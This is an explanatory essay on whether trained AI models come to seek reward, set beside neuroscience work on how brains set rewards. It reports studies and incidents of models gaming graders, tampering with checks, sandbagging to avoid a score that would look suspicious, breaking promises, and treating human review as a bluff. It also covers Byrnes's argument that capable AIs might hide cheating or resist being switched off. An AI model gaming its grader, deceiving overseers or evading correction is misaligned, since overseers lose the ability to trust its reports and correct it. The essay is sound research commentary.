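Language models are trained on text that discusses rewards and graders, so they could aim at either. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues reported that models trained on tasks they could game occasionally went on to alter their own reward. Altering the reward comes closer to pressing Turner's button than running past a coin does. It still doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because a model that has learned to take any available shortcut might alter its reward as just another shortcut.

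Cheating has since become common enough to make measurements unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat.

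METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs and using forbidden strategies, whatever the motive. NIST, the US standards agency, also judges cheating by what the evaluator intended and doesn't try to work out what the model understood. A model with a high cheating rate could therefore be cheating out of habit or to pursue a goal.

Some models have cheated in ways that look more like pursuit of a good score than a fixed habit. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in early submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A fixed habit wouldn't involve gathering information about a grader or trying to avoid suspicion. However, a model could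 pursue a good score as a means of finishing the task it was given.

Models can also learn to cheat without reward. *Countdown-Code* describes a test in which a model can either solve a maths problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Models learned to tamper by imitating example solutions, even when only 1 percent of the examples contained tampering. Later training on reward could strengthen the habit.

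*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's online name), reports that a model can become more prone to reward hacking even when every outcome in its training is labeled correctly. An analysis added to the post found that 50 percent of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned a test and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. Training may have strengthened that reasoning along with the correct answers. That would fit Turner's account of how learning works, but it would also be a way for training to make a model focus more on its grader.

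Models differ in how far their reward hacking spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking spread from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Hacking that stays within one kind of problem looks like a narrow habit, but hacking that spreads could be either a broader habit or a goal.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards in production-style training could make a model misbehave more widely. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as models learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. But a model that has learned to cheat in general could also misbehave elsewhere without wanting reward. The result is therefore evidence against the view that the model learned only a narrow habit, but it doesn't show what the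 model's goal is.

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the hack during training, so the model no longer earns reward for something they didn't want. Højmark and colleagues say this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. The hack can earn the same reward with or without the request, so what the model learns must also depend on what it takes the hack to mean.

### What models write about their graders

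Researchers can also study the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of the o3 model's training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario described in the task. Metagaming increased during RL, including on engineering tests and in cases where the reasoning did not get longer.

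Safety training had uneven effects. These figures compare a late stage of the run with the released model on three tests:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model falsifies records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Whether it claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
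| Whether it does badly on purpose when a high score would block its release | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

The fall in the first row could mean that the model acquired better motives or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

A model that thinks about a grader also doesn't necessarily do what the grader rewards. In another of their tests, the model considered more and more ideas about what would earn reward as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training, and the model showed no misbehaviour on some of the tests from the Anthropic study.

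*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) allows for this problem when a user claims to be a grader by recording separately whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. Only the second suggests that the grader affected the decision, and even then the stated reason may not be the real one.

Researchers can look inside a model for evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence of a goal than awareness alone, because the representation was helping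 the model earn reward.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, the reason they gave most often was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that the scorer had become a target, but it doesn't show whether the agents wanted a good score for its own sake.

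### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one thing and its leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

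They could have put the same claims in a prompt, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did what the user wanted after deciding that a conflict between user and grader was a test. The researchers then measured how much the two copies differed:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when their preferences are reversed

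The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the other party. It should be about zero for a model acting from habit.

The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of o3's RL run, the average gap grew whenever the grader conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law. It changed much less when two of the others conflicted. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some of the other tests.

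A further experiment raised the stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
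| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2.1 at the early stage, (0.40/0.60) / (0.24/0.76), and by about 68 at the late stage, (0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91). The late model had broken the promise nearly as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It behaved as though it already assumed that the grader cared only about the task, and it became much more honest when the documents said otherwise.

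This result supports the view that reward became a goal more strongly than the others do. A habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates under both beliefs, and a wish to please OpenAI's leadership would have produced the opposite pattern. But the evidence of growth comes from a single training run, at stages before safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

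They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a GPT-OSS model and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model respond to its grader's preferences about coding style, so learning to cheat seems to have produced something closer to a goal, at least in the GPT-OSS model.

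### Pursuit in training, habit in everyday use

People who use these models every day may find this picture hard to recognise. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes, a tirade* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost daily and rarely, if ever, sees it cheat. If the model pursued graders everywhere, it should waste time looking for answer keys during ordinary discussions of software design. The author argues that everyday use mostly reveals reflexes, such as irritating phrases that the model can't seem to drop.

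One of the researchers behind the belief experiments replied that models do cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding. The author accepted that this was plausible and that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. They still disagree, mainly about how often this happens outside training and tests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations but not others, so the same model could pursue reward in a coding test and act from habit in a conversation.

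A comment on the essay suggests that good behaviour in everyday use could come from reward-seeking. When training tasks resemble real work and the grader uses many criteria, a model can't easily find ways to exploit the grader, so the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. If so, a helpful conversation is weak evidence against reward-seeking.

The experiments also leave open why a model would seek its grader's approval. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested whether models follow an instruction when a hint indicates that disobeying it will earn reward. The late stage of o3 followed the hint more often than the early stage or the released model. It even decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt warned that people would review such cases, and in some of those instances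 it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

A commenter took this open cheating as evidence that the model pursued reward for its own sake, because a model with a secret long-term plan would have hidden the cheating. One of the experimenters replied that a model with such a plan might also have learned that pursuing reward directly usually works. Before safety training, it would have had little reason to think that cheating openly could have a downside.

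If the model wanted approval for some further purpose, it would be pursuing reward without valuing it for its own sake, as people work for money to spend on other things. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about.

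## Could the brain's reward system serve as a model for giving AI good values?

The TD error corrects a learner's predictions of reward but doesn't determine what counts as a reward. Juice worked as a reward in Schultz's experiments because the monkeys' brains treated it as one, and the dopamine recordings don't show how they did that. Anyone who wants to copy the brain's way of acquiring values has to find out how the brain determines what is rewarding, because two learners with the same learning rule but different rewards will learn to pursue different things.

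RL theory doesn't help here because its algorithms work the same way wherever the reward comes from, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Textbook diagrams put the source of reward outside the agent, which is roughly right for an AI system, since a programmer decides what to score. Singh and colleagues call this picture seriously misleading for animals. Food comes from outside, but the animal's brain turns it into a reward signal, using inborn circuits and information about the state of the body. So for the part of the brain that learns, the rest of the animal is part of the environment.

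Inborn rewards include much more than food and drink. A longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes hungry rats that explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. If animals explored only because they had learned that it leads to food, their interest should fade once exploring stops leading to food. Their interest doesn't fade, and children start exploring soon after birth, so evolution probably built the interest in.

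### What kind of reward would evolution favour?

Singh and colleagues define the best reward function as the one with the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the whole life of an agent that learns from the reward function r, F measures the fitness of that life, and the average covers the environments the agent might be born into.

In their first simulation, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry and nothing for drinking, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

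| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row, which penalises thirst by 0.04, mattered most. Thirst doesn't directly reduce fitness, yet every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some agents were rewarded so much for not being thirsty that they didn't eat enough.

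In another simulation, food appeared in boxes, but only after the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function rewarded opening a box, even an empty one. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived.

A good reward function therefore needn't resemble the result it is meant to bring about, and a developer who wants a kind AI might have to reward something other than kind acts. Singh and colleagues could search for good rewards because a computer could count each agent's meals, but nobody has a comparable score for good values. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), there is no central score. Agents inherit reward functions from their parents and live or die according to their age and energy. This favours rewards that make the population grow, which won't necessarily make agents kind.

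### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed overnight what 12 rats found rewarding. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came with sugar water, and a third came with nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall to avoid it.

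After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a serious shortage of salt, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had found the salt water disgusting every time before and hadn't tasted it since the injections. They still ignored the third lever, so the shortage hadn't just made them more interested in levers generally. Once their salt levels had recovered, much of the attraction disappeared.

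A stored TD value can't change this way. Suppose the salt water is worth −1 to a rat with enough salt, γ = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the value of the lever is

−(1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ −0.995.

The injection doesn't alter this number, because TD learning changes a value only after an error, and the rat has had no new experience of the lever. When the lever comes out, the rat should back away. Even if the salt water is now worth +1, the rat has to taste it to learn that. After n tastes the value is

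1 − 1.995 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is still about −0.06 after six tastes and becomes positive only at the seventh. It doesn't help to treat "lever while short of salt" as a separate situation. The rat has no experience of that situation, so its value would be 0 and the rat should be indifferent.

A learner that predicts the taste itself, as in Gardner and colleagues' theory, can do better, because it can apply whatever saltiness is worth at the moment. But a rat that has only ever disliked strong salt has no memory from which to work out that it is now worth +1. The new worth has to come from an inborn response to the body's need for salt. Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which a cue's pull depends on its learned value r and a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body:

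pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

Normally κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If r is −1 and nothing of value follows, a κ of 10 gives −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the rat approaches the lever. The formula doesn't explain why κ affects the salt lever in particular. If κ rose to 10 for every cue, the third lever's value would have risen from 0 to 2.3, but the rats ignored that lever.

In earlier experiments by other researchers, salt-starved rats that had to choose an action to get salt failed to do so until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats behaved differently because the lever was a cue that could become attractive in itself.

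### Fixed circuits and a learned world

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Steven Byrnes treats the experiment as a clue for AI. A rat's genes contain nothing about levers. The rat learned about the lever during its life and stored that knowledge in unlabelled connections, yet its inborn circuits made it want the lever at the right moment. A developer who wants a trained network to care about people and their suffering has a similar problem, because the network may represent them somewhere, but the developer doesn't know where. Byrnes has since marked the essay as deprecated because of its mistakes, though he thinks some of it still holds.

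Part of the solution may be for inborn circuits to provide training signals for learned ones. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* suggests that some brain circuits learn when to trigger a flinch through supervised learning. Another circuit could learn to predict a salty taste from sights in the same way, using signals from the tongue as the correct answers. A simple inborn rule could then make whatever activates that circuit attractive when the body is low on salt.

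Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the general theory Byrnes has built from ideas like this. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like an untrained neural network, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards. *Big picture* puts the learning subsystem at up to 96 percent of the human brain by volume, everything except the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes called this a working assumption and said he hadn't looked closely at the evidence for it.

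Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that the brain learns from many cost functions, thinks inborn goals play a large role in ability as well. His December 2025 interview with Patel opens under the heading "The brain's secret sauce is the reward functions, not the architecture". Patel had asked why language models have only a fraction of people's abilities despite learning from so much more data. If well-chosen rewards are the answer, AI companies have a commercial reason to study the brain's reward circuits, though the rewards that make a child learn quickly may not be the ones that make the child kind.

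### Is kindness part of the reward?

Salt is an easy case because the tongue detects it, but no sense organ detects whether another person is well. Byrnes nevertheless thinks human kindness depends on inborn rewards, and he explains why in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Byrnes imagines watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it only if they want some. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what others are doing, especially people they admire. Byrnes thinks this pull comes from the brain's reward function, because knowing what other people do and feel can't by itself make anyone care about it. A sociopath, for example, may understand people very well without caring about them. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy accidentally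 taught them to fake it better.

Sociopaths are good evidence that a person can understand something without caring about it. They are weaker evidence about where caring comes from, since an inborn difference in reward could work together with upbringing. Shard theory also starts from inborn rewards, but it gives a larger role to what a person experiences afterwards.

Nobody can yet copy the relevant circuits because nobody knows how they work. Byrnes suspects that they respond to a person's thoughts as well as to what happens to the person. If so, an AI developer would need a way to read the AI's plans and base its reward on them, which is much harder than scoring the results of its actions.

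An exact copy of the brain's reward system might also fail to give an AI good values. Byrnes uses the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took what they had as an example of what AIs without compassion could do to people. But those Europeans presumably had ordinary human social instincts, which evidently allow people to be kind to some and brutal to others. An AI with the same instincts might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.

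### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a different source of reward. They expect AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience, because human data can't take them beyond what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through practice. By early 2026, Silver had a new company that aimed to build an endlessly learning superintelligence.

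Developers often train language models on people's judgements of an answer, made before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure those consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would depend on whether the people who ate the cake liked it. Exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide levels could all serve as grounded rewards.

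An agent that pursued one such measurement forever would be a poor assistant, even if Silver was right in 2021 that a single reward could make it intelligent. So Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to its user. A neural network would take in what the user says and what happens in the world, and produce the reward as a single number. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps. If they became unhappy with the results, their feedback would change how the network combined these measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

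They think this could make an agent safer than a system with fixed goals. If the agent started to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human alarm would change its reward before it got far. They compare this to the way people set each other goals and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole. They accept that this approach can't guarantee perfect alignment, and say that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

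### The step counter on the paint shaker

Byrnes agrees that future AI will probably learn this way. His objection is that every reward in the proposal has a better-scoring alternative to doing what the user wants. For example, an AI could raise a step count by fixing the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Some invented daily scores show why adjusting the mix doesn't help:

| Measurement | Score for honest help | Score for cheating | How the AI cheats |
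|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, in thousands | 8 | 100 | Puts the tracker on a paint shaker |
| Hours of sleep | 7 | 20 | Drugs the user |
| User's rating out of 10 | 8 | 10 | Threatens the user |

An AI that cheats in all three ways gets a higher total reward than an honest one, no matter what positive weights the reward function gives these measurements. Byrnes compares the space of possible rewards to a snake pit, where having a clever way to choose between the snakes doesn't help.

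Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would notice the paint shaker on the first day and complain. Byrnes accepts that such correction works now and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail when an AI plans well enough to foresee the complaint, because the AI can then hide its behavior or make itself hard to switch off. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI's early failures will be visible and small enough to correct.

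In a comment below his post, Byrnes expected AI companies to train out the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without needing any new ideas. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 suggests he was too optimistic. Correction by trial and error may be less reliable than even Byrnes assumed, at least for language models.

Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that failures of this kind will become serious again because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. This is less convincing against Silver and Sutton, whose reward function is a neural network. A language model in that role would have learned that nobody who asks to get fitter means the paint shaker. Byrnes replies that a learned reward changes how an AI can cheat but doesn't prevent it, and that a capable agent could search for whatever its grader fails to detect.

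Even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because an agent that plans with learned values uses its critic to choose an action before any reward arrives. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which stops opioids from being rewarding, and so change their own reward to suit what they have come to value. That is admirable in a person, but a developer who relies on reward to control an AI would not want the AI to do the same.

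Today's language models have an advantage here because they learn first from text by people, most of whom have social instincts. Byrnes counts the models' apparent niceness as some evidence that they really are nice. Silver and Sutton's agents could also begin with human text, but experience would gradually outweigh it. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to their essay, objects that this emphasis on experience neglects how much people learn from each other through language.

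Byrnes thinks that a reward function for a capable and compassionate AI probably exists, since people can be both, but he says neither he nor anyone else has a plan for finding it. He also warns that developers can build profitable agents without one, because trial and error will fix the failures that customers see.
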